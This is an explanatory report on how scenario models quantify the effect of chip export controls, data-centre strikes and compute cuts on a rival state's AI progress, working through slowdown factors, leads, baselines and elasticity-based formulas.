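# How one state's compute slowdown affects a rival's AI progress in scenario models

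## The question, the actors and the actions

Advanced AI development requires large numbers of specialised chips, which provide the compute (processing capacity) that developers use to train AI models, run them and run research experiments. American companies design most of these chips, and a single Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them. Since October 2022 the US government has used this position to keep the best chips from China. Forecasters have built models to estimate whether such a restriction, or a much harsher one, would delay a Chinese developer in reaching a given capability, and by how long.

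Observation alone cannot answer this question, because the answer compares two histories and only one of them happens. Suppose a Chinese developer, left alone, would have an AI system able to do all of a programmer's work by June 2031, but under a restriction gets there in June 2033. The restriction delays the developer by two years, but once it is in force, nobody can observe the earlier date. The path without the restriction, called the baseline, has to come from a model, and so does the slower path if the restriction is still hypothetical. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether these paths are calculated by a model or assumed in advance.

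In nearly all the models, the rivals are the United States and China. Together they account for about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Governments in these models give orders to the companies that hold the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The Chinese companies include Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Two suppliers elsewhere also matter. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes almost all the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced circuits.

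### Four actions, and whose compute each one reduces

Chip denial means keeping chips, chipmaking equipment or rented computing capacity from a rival. It reduces only the compute the rival has yet to acquire, since chips already in Chinese data centres keep working. But a country that stopped receiving new chips would soon have a small fraction of the compute it would otherwise have had, because the world's stock is growing so fast. Stanford HAI estimates that global AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, and at that rate about 70% of it is less than a year old.

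Strikes on data centres remove chips that the rival already has. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a modelling study of such attacks, also covers strikes on chip factories. Damage from factory strikes is harder to confine to one side. TSMC mainly supplies American companies, but destroying its plants would also reduce the supply of chips smuggled into China.

In an own slowdown, a state restricts its own developers by limiting their compute, their use of AI to automate research, or the models they may release. If the United States does this, China keeps all its chips. Chinese progress may still slow, because a follower that copies the leader's ideas and trains on its models' outputs has less to copy, but a modeller has to decide how large to make this indirect effect. American progress is certain to slow, so the gap between the two countries can narrow even if both slow down.

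A joint cap is a limit that rival states accept together and verify. It reduces compute on both sides, provided both comply.

### Stories and equations

A scenario model here means a dated account of how AI development might go, with stated quantities such as chips, research speed and capability. Some are narratives. A clear example is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which provides the quantitative backing for a story about Europe's place in AI and is open about its method. It puts China's present share of world AI compute at about 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes that this rises to around 15% by 2031. In an epilogue where Europe builds far more data centres, it assumes that the American share falls by about nine percentage points and the Chinese share by about one and a half. The forecast gives reasons for each figure. For example, China has less to lose when American chips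 go to Europe instead, because it is separating its chip supply from the West. But because the 15% is an assumption, the story can't show whether chip controls would hold China to that share.

Other scenario models are systems of equations, which the modeller runs forward from chosen inputs to find when a capability arrives. Several slowdown studies build on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read narrative scenario. The model predicts when AI systems will reach milestones such as full automation of coding and then superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

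The strike study uses such equations to estimate the delay an attack would cause. It first sets the level of capability that the attacker wants to prevent. It then projects how much compute the United States and China will each have, using an existing forecast of global growth and data on each country's share. Next, it uses the AI Futures software equations to calculate how quickly algorithms would improve with that compute. Finally, it removes the compute that an attack would destroy, repeats the calculation and compares the two dates at which the capability arrives.

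In a model built from equations, the rival's delay is a result, but it still depends on many assumptions, so the two kinds of model differ less than they seem to. China's compute before the attack is an input, and the modeller chooses whether its government then hands the surviving chips to a single company. One of the most important numbers in the AI Futures Model, the sensitivity of software progress to the compute available for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers. With equations, a sceptic can change one of these assumptions and see how far the answer moves, which isn't possible with a story.

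### Counting compute

Chips differ greatly in speed, so compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of number of chips. One H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose figures many of these models use, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips (*AI Chip Owners*). Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The Stanford report puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100e, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000.

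H100e measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Training also depends on how fast data moves between a chip and its memory and between chips, and on the software that runs the hardware. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's rated 16-bit speed but reached only about 60% of the H100's performance when DeepSeek tested it. Counting in H100e therefore probably overstates the performance of China's home-made chips somewhat.

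An AI system's capability depends on both hardware and software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of computation, and it rises as researchers find better algorithms. The scenario models use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency, as their measure of capability. A developer that uses 100 units of computation at a software efficiency of 1 ends with 100 units of effective compute. A rival that uses 50 units at an efficiency of 2 also ends with 100, so the models treat the two systems as equally capable.

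Estimates of how fast software efficiency rises vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year, while *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a study of sudden compute cuts built on the AI Futures Model, uses perhaps tenfold. Efficiency doubles in a little under seven months at the first rate and in under four at the second. If losing chips did not slow software progress, which is uncertain, a developer whose chip stock was otherwise constant would end up only four to seven months behind its old path after losing half its chips.

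There is also a choice to make about software improvements that arrive after the computation has been spent. Several well-known models multiply all the training computation a developer has ever used, C, by its present software efficiency, S, so that effective compute is E = C × S. Double S overnight and E doubles too, with no further training. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* lets effective compute accumulate instead, so that its rate of increase is

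dE/dt = T × S,

where T is the computation that goes into training per year. A better algorithm then raises the value of future training and leaves past training as it was. For a developer with a steady supply of chips the difference hardly matters. For one that has just lost most of them it matters a good deal, because the first formula lets the developer collect the full benefit of every new idea without the hardware to train on it, and so makes the loss look milder than it is.

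### Three uses of compute

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* divides a developer's research compute into three parts, and a shortage affects each part through a different mechanism.

The first is training, the long final runs that produce a new model. With fewer chips, a run of a given size takes longer, or the developer chooses a smaller run. This directly slows growth in the hardware part of effective compute.

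Developers also need chips for experiments. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trying them, and each trial uses chips, so a developer short of chips tests fewer ideas and its software efficiency rises more slowly. The four-to-seven-month figure above therefore understates the setback for the developer that lost its chips. In the AI Futures equations, software progress depends almost entirely on experiment compute during the period when AI is speeding up AI research.

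The third is running automated researchers, AI systems that write code and carry out research tasks. These systems also need chips, so a laboratory that relies on them loses research labor when it loses compute, unlike one that employs only people.

The study assumes that a developer facing a compute cut shrinks all three research uses in the same proportion, but real developers have some choice. Blablová and Rahman note that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips to serve models to users and reserve their Nvidia chips for training. Serving users is not one of the three research uses, so a company can protect its research for a while by letting customers wait, though it loses some revenue.

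### US chip controls from 2022 to January 2026

Chip denial is the only one of the four actions with a real track record between these two countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the first controls on advanced AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds, both of which a chip had to cross to fall under that rule. One was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The other was 600 gigabytes per second of data traffic with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 crossed both, so Nvidia kept selling to China by offering the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower connections.

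An update on 17 October 2023 closed that route. The *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists the Biden administration's stated objectives as blunting China's military modernisation and maintaining US military leadership. The modellers instead measure how long the controls delay a named AI capability, and the controls may do better or worse against the government's objectives than on that measure.

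In January 2025 the same administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have extended licence requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework. The controls on China remained, but the chips China could buy under them kept changing. In April the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences to sell the chip.

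The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump said the United States would allow exports of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial to such applications for China and Macau; they now review them case by case. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists some of the limits: an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the presumption of denial still applies to re-exports and to transfers within China.

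Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the H200 decision narrowed the gap between the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States and the best one Nvidia could send to China. The gap fell from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54, the same as the 2022 thresholds would have produced. They assume that the controls work and that no company outside them sells anything comparable. The calculation compares single chips and doesn't measure how many China gets.

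### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the most recent figures on each country's share of AI compute, in an October 2026 entry that draws on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

Other counts put China's share between 5% and nearly 12%, so a model's starting point depends on which one it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of all China's compute, and including it raises China's share to roughly 8%. Europe 2031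 uses the same ownership data but gets 11.5% when it counts in gigawatts, because Chinese chips draw more electricity for the same work.

The ownership figure also omits compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries. US controls generally permitted this when Epoch AI published *Chip smuggling* in April 2026, before the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. A Chinese developer could therefore have access to more compute than China's share of the world's chips would suggest.

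## How a slowdown is put into numbers

Different studies could correctly describe the same restriction as slowing the rival by a factor of two, delaying it by two years, or leaving it two and a half years behind the leader. To see how these measures relate, suppose the rival is 24 months from a milestone, such as an AI system that can do all of a programmer's work, and the leader is 18 months from it. The leader has 3.6 million H100e of compute and the rival has one million.

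### Compute ratio and compute share

The compute ratio in this example is 3.6 to 1, so the rival has 22% of the combined stock. Narrative scenarios often start from figures like these. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projects that China will keep about 12% of the world's AI compute through 2027 while the total grows by a factor of 2.25 each year.

A compute ratio depends heavily on what the modeller counts. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that if China got no American chips, legally or by smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The range comes entirely from whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their speed in 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate covers only one year's production, so it can't replace a ratio of total compute stocks.

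National ratios also leave out how each country divides its chips. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts the US share of advanced AI chips at about 75% and China's at 15%, yet its scenario has China only three to six months behind. In the scenario, China pools most of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The American advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of five between the countries to a factor of 1.5 to 2 between the projects.

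A country's total compute is still the better measure for some purposes. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that with ten times China's compute, the United States can put proportionally more AI workers into its economy. It would keep that advantage even if the two countries' best models were equally capable.

A compute ratio or share does not by itself give a timeline. If the rival in the example loses half its chips, the ratio doubles to 7.2 to 1, but its 24 months could become 27 or 48, depending on how progress responds to compute.

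### Slowdown factors and percentage cuts

A slowdown factor is how many times longer the same progress takes after the restriction than in the baseline. If the rival's rate of progress halves permanently, progress that takes 24 months in the baseline takes 48, which is a factor of 2. The main result of the study of sudden compute cuts described earlier is that a tenfold cut produces a slowdown factor of about 6.

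The delay caused by a given slowdown factor depends on how much progress the rival has left to make. A factor of six delays the rival by ten months if it was two months from the milestone, and by ten years if it was two years away.

A slowdown factor can also be written as a percentage cut in the rate of progress. A factor of F is a cut of 1 − 1/F, so a factor of 2 is a 50% cut, a factor of 5 is an 80% cut and a factor of 10 is a 90% cut. Percentages make severe restrictions look more alike than they are, since going from an 80% cut to a 90% cut doubles the time needed. "50% slower" is also ambiguous, because it can mean half the rate or that the work takes 50% longer, which is a cut of only a third.

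The rate also needs a unit, usually growth in effective compute. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines this growth unusually precisely. Its measure is how much more compute a team would have needed to match a newer model using an older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt to the extra compute. METR uses this to describe a speed-up in which a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happens every four months. Undoing that speed-up would cut the rate by 67%, a slowdown factor of 3.

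Neither measure shows how long a restriction lasts. Suppose the rival is 24 months from a milestone when a restriction halves its rate of progress for 12 months, after which the rate recovers fully. The rival makes six months' worth of progress during that year and needs another 18 months after it, so it reaches the milestone after 30 months. The slowdown factor is 2 during the restriction but 1.25 over the whole period. If a modeller reports "a 50% cut" without a duration, readers can't tell whether the rival takes 30 months or, if the cut lasts until the milestone, 48.

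### The AI R&D progress multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, measures how much AI systems speed up AI research. Its AI R&D progress multiplier is the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI help that equal one week with it, assuming no significant increase in compute. The paper puts the multiplier at 5 when AI can do all the coding in AI research as well as the best human, 25 when it matches the best human researchers, 250 when it is vastly better than them at AI research, and 2,000 at superintelligence.

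To forecast the time between two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, they give a 15% chance that no further work is needed and otherwise a median of four years. They then simulate the step with the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, and the median time falls to 0.3 years, or about four months.

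The multiplier is useful for modeling a slowdown that a state imposes on itself by restricting automated research. Suppose all the rival's progress in the example comes from better algorithms, and AI help doubles the speed of that progress. If the rival's government banned that help, the multiplier would fall from 2 to 1 and the 24 months would become 48.

Dividing a developer's rate of progress by its multiplier overstates how much a ban would slow the developer, because the multiplier applies only to algorithms and real developers also progress by adding chips. Suppose that without AI help, chips and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. A multiplier of 5 raises the contribution from algorithms to five units and the total from two units to six. Taking the AI help away returns the total to two units, which is a slowdown by a factor of 3, not 5.

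### Delay and lead

A milestone delay is the extra calendar time before the rival reaches a named capability. The permanent halving delays the rival by 24 months, and the one-year halving by six. The strike study uses this measure, which suits a government that wants to know how long an attack would delay a rival. The measure does not account for what the leader does during that time.

The lead is the calendar time between the leader reaching a capability and the rival reaching it. In the example, it starts at six months.

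| | No restriction | Rate halved permanently | Rate halved for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's time to the milestone | 24 months | 48 months | 30 months |
| Slowdown factor over the whole stretch | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Average cut in the rate of progress | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Milestone delay | 0 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Leader's time to the milestone | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
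| Lead | 6 months | 30 months | 12 months |

The lead grows by exactly the length of the delay here, but only because the leader's date stays fixed.

The more AI speeds up research, the more progress a lead of a given length represents. Dean's forecast puts the leading company's multiplier on algorithmic research speed at 4 in the first quarter of 2027 and 50 in the third. At those speeds, a two-month lead equals eight months of unaided research in the first quarter and 100 months in the third. The three-to-six-month Chinese lag in *AI 2027* is therefore a much larger capability gap at the end of the story than at the start.

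### From a compute ratio to a lead

A simple formula converts a compute ratio into a lead. Suppose the leader has R times the rival's effective compute, and each side's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. The rival reaches the leader's present level once it has grown by a factor of R, which takes ln(R)/ln(g) years. In months,

lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g).

A tenfold gap in effective compute is a lead of about 17 months if effective compute grows 5x a year, 11 months at 13x and 8 months at 30x. Faster growth shortens the lead because the rival closes the same gap sooner.

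At 13x growth, the example's 3.6-to-1 ratio corresponds to the original six-month lead. Halving the rival's chips raises the ratio to 7.2 to 1 and the lead to about nine months. This adds only three months, whereas halving the rival's rate of progress added 24. The formula lowers the rival's starting point but leaves its growth rate unchanged. If having fewer chips also slows the rival's software progress, it will fall further behind each year, which the formula doesn't account for.

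The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, so the 5x case assumes no software progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of software progress, which range from a little under 3x to 4x a year. Combined with 5x growth in training computation, they give 14x to 20x a year. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth about 13 months, which implies growth of 13x a year. Growth of 30x would require software efficiency to rise sixfold a year.

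It may rise faster than that for a follower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates, from models from 2023 to 2025, that the computation needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A rival has to match existing capabilities to close a lead, so this seems the more relevant rate, if it is right. If training computation also grows 5x a year, a tenfold ratio would amount to only five or six months.

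The formula also depends on both sides having equally good software. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. An improvement that helps both sides equally leaves the ratio unchanged, so the gap narrows only if the poorer developers gain more. The essay finds no reason to expect them to invent better algorithms faster, since richer developers can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Each side can also copy the other. The gain that most favors poorer developers is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, and the essay's tentative guess is that this narrows a tenfold gap severalfold. If distillation reduced the effective ratio to three, the lead at 13x growth would drop from 11 months to five.

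A constant ratio is another strong assumption, particularly for chip denial, which is supposed to make the ratio grow. Suppose the leader starts with a tenfold advantage in effective compute, and its effective compute grows 13x a year while the rival's grows 9x. The rival would need about 13 months to reach the leader's current level. Two years later, it would need about 17 months to reach the leader's level at that time.

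Finally, effective compute fully determines capability in the formula. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, save more computation at larger scales, so one software multiplier can't be exact for both developers. Copying also takes time, since even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

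### Choosing the baseline

The measured slowdown from a restriction depends on the baseline the modeller compares it with. Suppose the rival would reach the milestone in 24 months if its chip stock kept growing, in 36 months if it kept its present chips and got no more, and in 48 months under the restriction. The slowdown is a factor of 2, or 24 months, if the baseline is a growing chip stock, and a factor of 1.33, or 12 months, if the baseline is a fixed one.

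Modellers use both frozen and growing compute baselines. The study of sudden compute cuts freezes compute in its baseline, which isolates the effect of losing chips a developer already has. The strike study lets baseline compute grow, so its delays also include the effect of losing chips that would have arrived later. A frozen baseline makes little sense for chip denial, because a complete halt to new chips would appear to have no effect.

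The size of a lead depends on which event counts as reaching a capability. Epoch AI dates models by public release and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because American companies often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Suppose the leader in the example finishes its model after 18 months but holds it back for three, and the rival releases its model as soon as it is finished, after 24 months. The lead is six months if measured by completion and three if measured by release. A law requiring the leader to test longer before release would further shrink the lead measured by release without helping the rival.

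The size of a lead also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compares the two in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, using Kimi-K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Measured backward, the gap is about four to five months, because American models had reached Kimi-K3's level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores that much earlier. Measured forward, it is 11 months, the time from the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until the trend for Chinese models reaches that model's level. For the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, the forward gap is a little under nine months. In this report, a lead means the forward gap, so the smaller backward figures aren't a fair test of it.

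If both sides slow down, the leader's lead can grow in calendar time without growing in capability. Halving both rates in the example means that the leader reaches the milestone after 36 months and the rival after 48, so the leader has 12 months instead of six before the rival matches it. But when the leader reaches the milestone, the rival has covered three-quarters of the distance, the same as without the slowdown.

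Converting a gap in index points into time also depends on whose rate of progress the modeller uses. Kimi-K3 is about 5.5 points behind Mythos Preview on the index, according to scaling01's preliminary figures. That gap is less than three months of progress at Anthropic's pace of 25 points a year, but nearly five months at Moonshot's pace of 13.8.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Even the simple formula produces a wide range of leads when its inputs vary. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the yearly growth in training computation. If software improves 3x to 4x a year, effective compute grows 12x to 24x a year. A compute ratio of 7 to 10 then gives a lead of about 7 to 11 months. This range does not indicate which values are more likely.

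Parameter sampling is a better method. The modeller assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, draws a value from each, runs the model, and repeats this many times. Each set of values should be run both with and without the slowdown, so that the slowdown is the only difference between the two runs. The modeller can then report the median delay and an interval, such as the range containing the middle 80% of results. The study of sudden compute cuts used this kind of sampling.

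The intervals can be very wide. Assuming that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Because the *AI 2027* story follows a single history, it uses one date, December 2027, and does not show this range.

Many published scenarios give only a single value, or a range with no probability. Dean's compute shares are mostly single values. The AI Futures Project gives no probability for its Chinese lag of three to six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a gap of one to two years as the aim of Chinese strategy, also without a probability. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell whether a lag of nine months would be a mild surprise or a serious failure of the forecast.

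An interval may also cover only part of the uncertainty. The 11-month forward gap for Mythos Preview has a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months, but scaling01 calculated it with that model's score fixed at 161, although the score has an interval of 158 to 166. Uncertainty about the equations is even harder to include. When the *AI 2027* forecasting model was rebuilt in late 2025, its predicted date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, more because of changes to the model than because of new data. Sampling the inputs of the old equations would not have measured the effect of replacing them.

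## From less compute to slower progress

A developer that loses 90% of its research compute should see its progress slow by less than a factor of ten, because it keeps its trained models and staff and continues to find better algorithms with its remaining chips. The 2026 study of sudden compute cuts, which builds on the AI Futures Model, estimates a slowdown factor of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The median drops to about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can do all of the developer's coding, probably because human researchers still do more of the work at that stage, and losing chips doesn't reduce their number.

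The baseline developer keeps its chips but gets no more, and its workforce also stops growing. The other developer starts with the same capability but loses 90% of its chips, and its chip count then stays at that level.

### Deriving the factor of six

In the study, effective compute E grows each year by T × S, training computation times software efficiency. Dividing by E gives the rate of progress, p, as a proportion of what the developer already has:

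p = T × S / E.

On the day of a k-fold cut, T falls by a factor of k. S and E don't change immediately, so p also falls by a factor of k. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, a tenfold cut reduces its growth to about 26% a year.

Software progress falls by less. In the model, software efficiency grows at the rate

s = Q / S^β,

where Q is research effort, the combined contribution of researchers and experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, software that is twice as efficient takes twice the effort to improve by a given percentage. A second number, the elasticity ζ, measures how much research effort depends on compute: a k-fold cut in compute reduces effort by a factor of k^ζ. If ζ is 1, a tenfold cut reduces effort tenfold. If ζ is 0.6, it reduces effort about fourfold.

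Just after the cut, software is improving faster than effective compute is growing. Suppose software efficiency was also rising tenfold a year. With a quarter of the research effort it would still rise by almost 80% a year, against 26% for effective compute. Each unit of training becomes more valuable as the software improves, so the rate of progress starts to recover. As long as T stays constant, it changes by

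dp/dt = p × (s − p).

Progress speeds up until effective compute is growing as fast as software. If s held steady, each doubling of effective compute would halve the gap between the two rates. A developer that was very close to a milestone when it lost its chips would reach the milestone before much of this recovery had happened, so its slowdown would be closer to ten than to six.

The recovery is only partial. The developer has less research effort than before. Because it has less computation for training, it also needs better software to reach any given capability, and software gets harder to improve as it gets better.

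To calculate the lasting slowdown, compare the two developers when they have the same effective compute. Once progress has settled, p equals s, so T × S / E = Q / S^β, which rearranges to

S^(1+β) = Q × E / T.

The cut makes T smaller by k and Q smaller by k^ζ, so the right-hand side grows by k^(1−ζ). At the same capability, the developer with fewer chips must therefore have software that is better by a factor of k^((1−ζ)/(1+β)). Its software progress is slower by k^ζ because of the lost research effort, and slower again by k^(β(1−ζ)/(1+β)) because it is improving better software. Multiplying these gives the slowdown factor:

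N = k^((ζ+β)/(1+β)).

This holds even if the two rates differ, as long as their ratio is the same for both developers.

The formula matches the two extreme cases in the study. If β is very large, software barely improves with or without the cut, so only the loss of training compute matters and N approaches k. If β is close to zero, software doesn't get harder to improve as it gets better, and N approaches k^ζ, the fall in research effort.

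The round values ζ = 0.6 and β = 0.8 are illustrative and don't come from the study, but they reproduce its median. With these values, a tenfold cut in chips reduces research effort by a factor of 4. At any given capability, the developer also has software about 1.7 times as efficient as it would have needed with all its chips, which makes further improvement 1.5 times harder. Multiplying the two effects gives a slowdown of 6 times. A fivefold cut slows progress by 3.5 times, and losing half the chips slows it by 1.7 times.

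Slowdown factor for a tenfold cut, by the two parameters:

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| ζ = 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| ζ = 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

In the study's simulations with median parameter values, the slowdown ranged only from 5.2 to about 6, depending on the capability at which compute was cut. The formula predicts this, since E does not appear in it.

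### Models that were built for growing compute

Older models were designed to answer a different question. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold, and possibly a hundredfold, each year during that period. The transition would take almost six years at a steady fivefold annual growth rate and two years at a hundredfold rate.

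Davidson's model, Epoch AI's GATE (a model of AI automation and the economy) and the original AI Futures Model all use the formula E = C × S, where C is the stock of past training and S is current software efficiency. After a sudden cut in compute, the modeller has to decide what happens to that stock, and neither obvious choice is right.

Suppose a developer has used 100 units of training computation at a software efficiency of 1. It normally uses another 100 units a year, and its software efficiency rises steadily from 1 to 2 over the next year. A tenfold cut reduces its training to 10 units a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the cut doesn't affect software efficiency.

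| Method | Effective compute at the start | After a year, no cut | After a year, tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stocks, and cut the stock of past training too | 100 | 400 | 40 |
| Multiply the stocks, and keep the stock of past training | 100 | 400 | 220 |
| Add up training as it happens | 100 | 250 | 115 |

The first method overstates the slowdown because it shows the developer ending the year less capable than it began, even though losing chips doesn't erase its best model. The second method understates the slowdown because it treats old training as if it had used the new software. Under this method, effective compute still more than doubles, and progress measured by growth rates is only 1.8 times slower. Adding up training as it happens gives a 6.6-fold slowdown in the same example.

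The third method also simplifies by treating all of AI development as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes start again from scratch, for instance to use a new architecture. A developer with a tenth of the chips would then rebuild its effective compute at a tenth of the speed. The study therefore concludes that a real tenfold cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than its estimate.

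Another simplification has the opposite effect. In the study, the developer cuts all uses of compute equally. A developer that can choose which uses to protect should do at least as well.

### Stopping growth without removing chips

The factor of six leaves out the chips the developer would have bought later. One of the AI Futures Model's creators has separately tested what happens if compute merely stops growing. With one set of inputs, the model predicts full automation of coding in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the automation of coding slips to 2039, making the wait about four times as long. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it slips only to March 2031. A halt in growth takes effect gradually because the developer starts with the same chips it would have had anyway.

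The step from automated coding to superintelligence then takes about four years in the run where growth stops in 2029. The usual 1.33 years cannot simply be multiplied by six to estimate how long the step would take after a cut, because that figure assumes that compute keeps growing and the baseline for the factor of six does not. If compute froze only when AI had automated coding, the baseline would probably lie between 1.33 and four years, so a tenfold cut at that point would make the step six times as long, or somewhere between eight and 24 years.

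*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* links progress to the growth of compute more directly. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The paper assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms and the time horizon eventually improve at steady rates proportional to it, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

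The paper applies this rule to OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay grows to seven years because more of the progress towards that milestone takes place after compute growth has slowed.

The seven-year delay and the factor of six describe different events. Under the time-horizon paper's rule, a developer that lost 90% of its compute and then resumed growing its compute at the old rate would eventually progress as fast as before. It would be behind by the time it took to replace the lost chips, or about 23 months if compute grows 3.3 times a year. The factor of six applies to a developer that never replaces them. A rival's ability to rebuild its stock can therefore matter more than the size of the loss.

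The evidence for the proportional rule is limited. The paper tests it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained several sizes with essentially the same algorithms. Time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute on a logarithmic scale, although it levelled off a little among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

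A more serious problem is that the paper's seven-month doubling time for the time horizon now looks too long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a range of four to seven months, based on METR's newer measurements. If compute growth has not sped up in proportion, something else has made progress faster. AI's own contribution to research is an obvious candidate, which the first paper excludes by assuming that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress.

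### Where the elasticities come from

Nobody has measured ζ by taking chips away from an AI developer. The AI Futures Model relies on interviews and surveys of AI researchers, from which its developers concluded that ten times more compute for experiments would multiply research effort by about 2.5, an elasticity of 0.4. With β at 0.8, this implies that a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress by a factor of 4.6.

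A rough calculation from an online discussion of export controls uses a slightly higher elasticity. By this estimate, a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower if the researchers are human and 3.5 times slower if AI does all the research. The human case assumes that research effort is proportional to the square root of compute, so the slowdown is a factor of 2.2. With automated researchers, the cut also reduces the number that the developer can run at once. Having fewer parallel researchers is less damaging than having slower ones, so this adds only 0.25 to the exponent, bringing it to 0.75. Five to the power of 0.75 is 3.3, which is rounded up to 3.5 because experiments are expected to matter more once research is automated.

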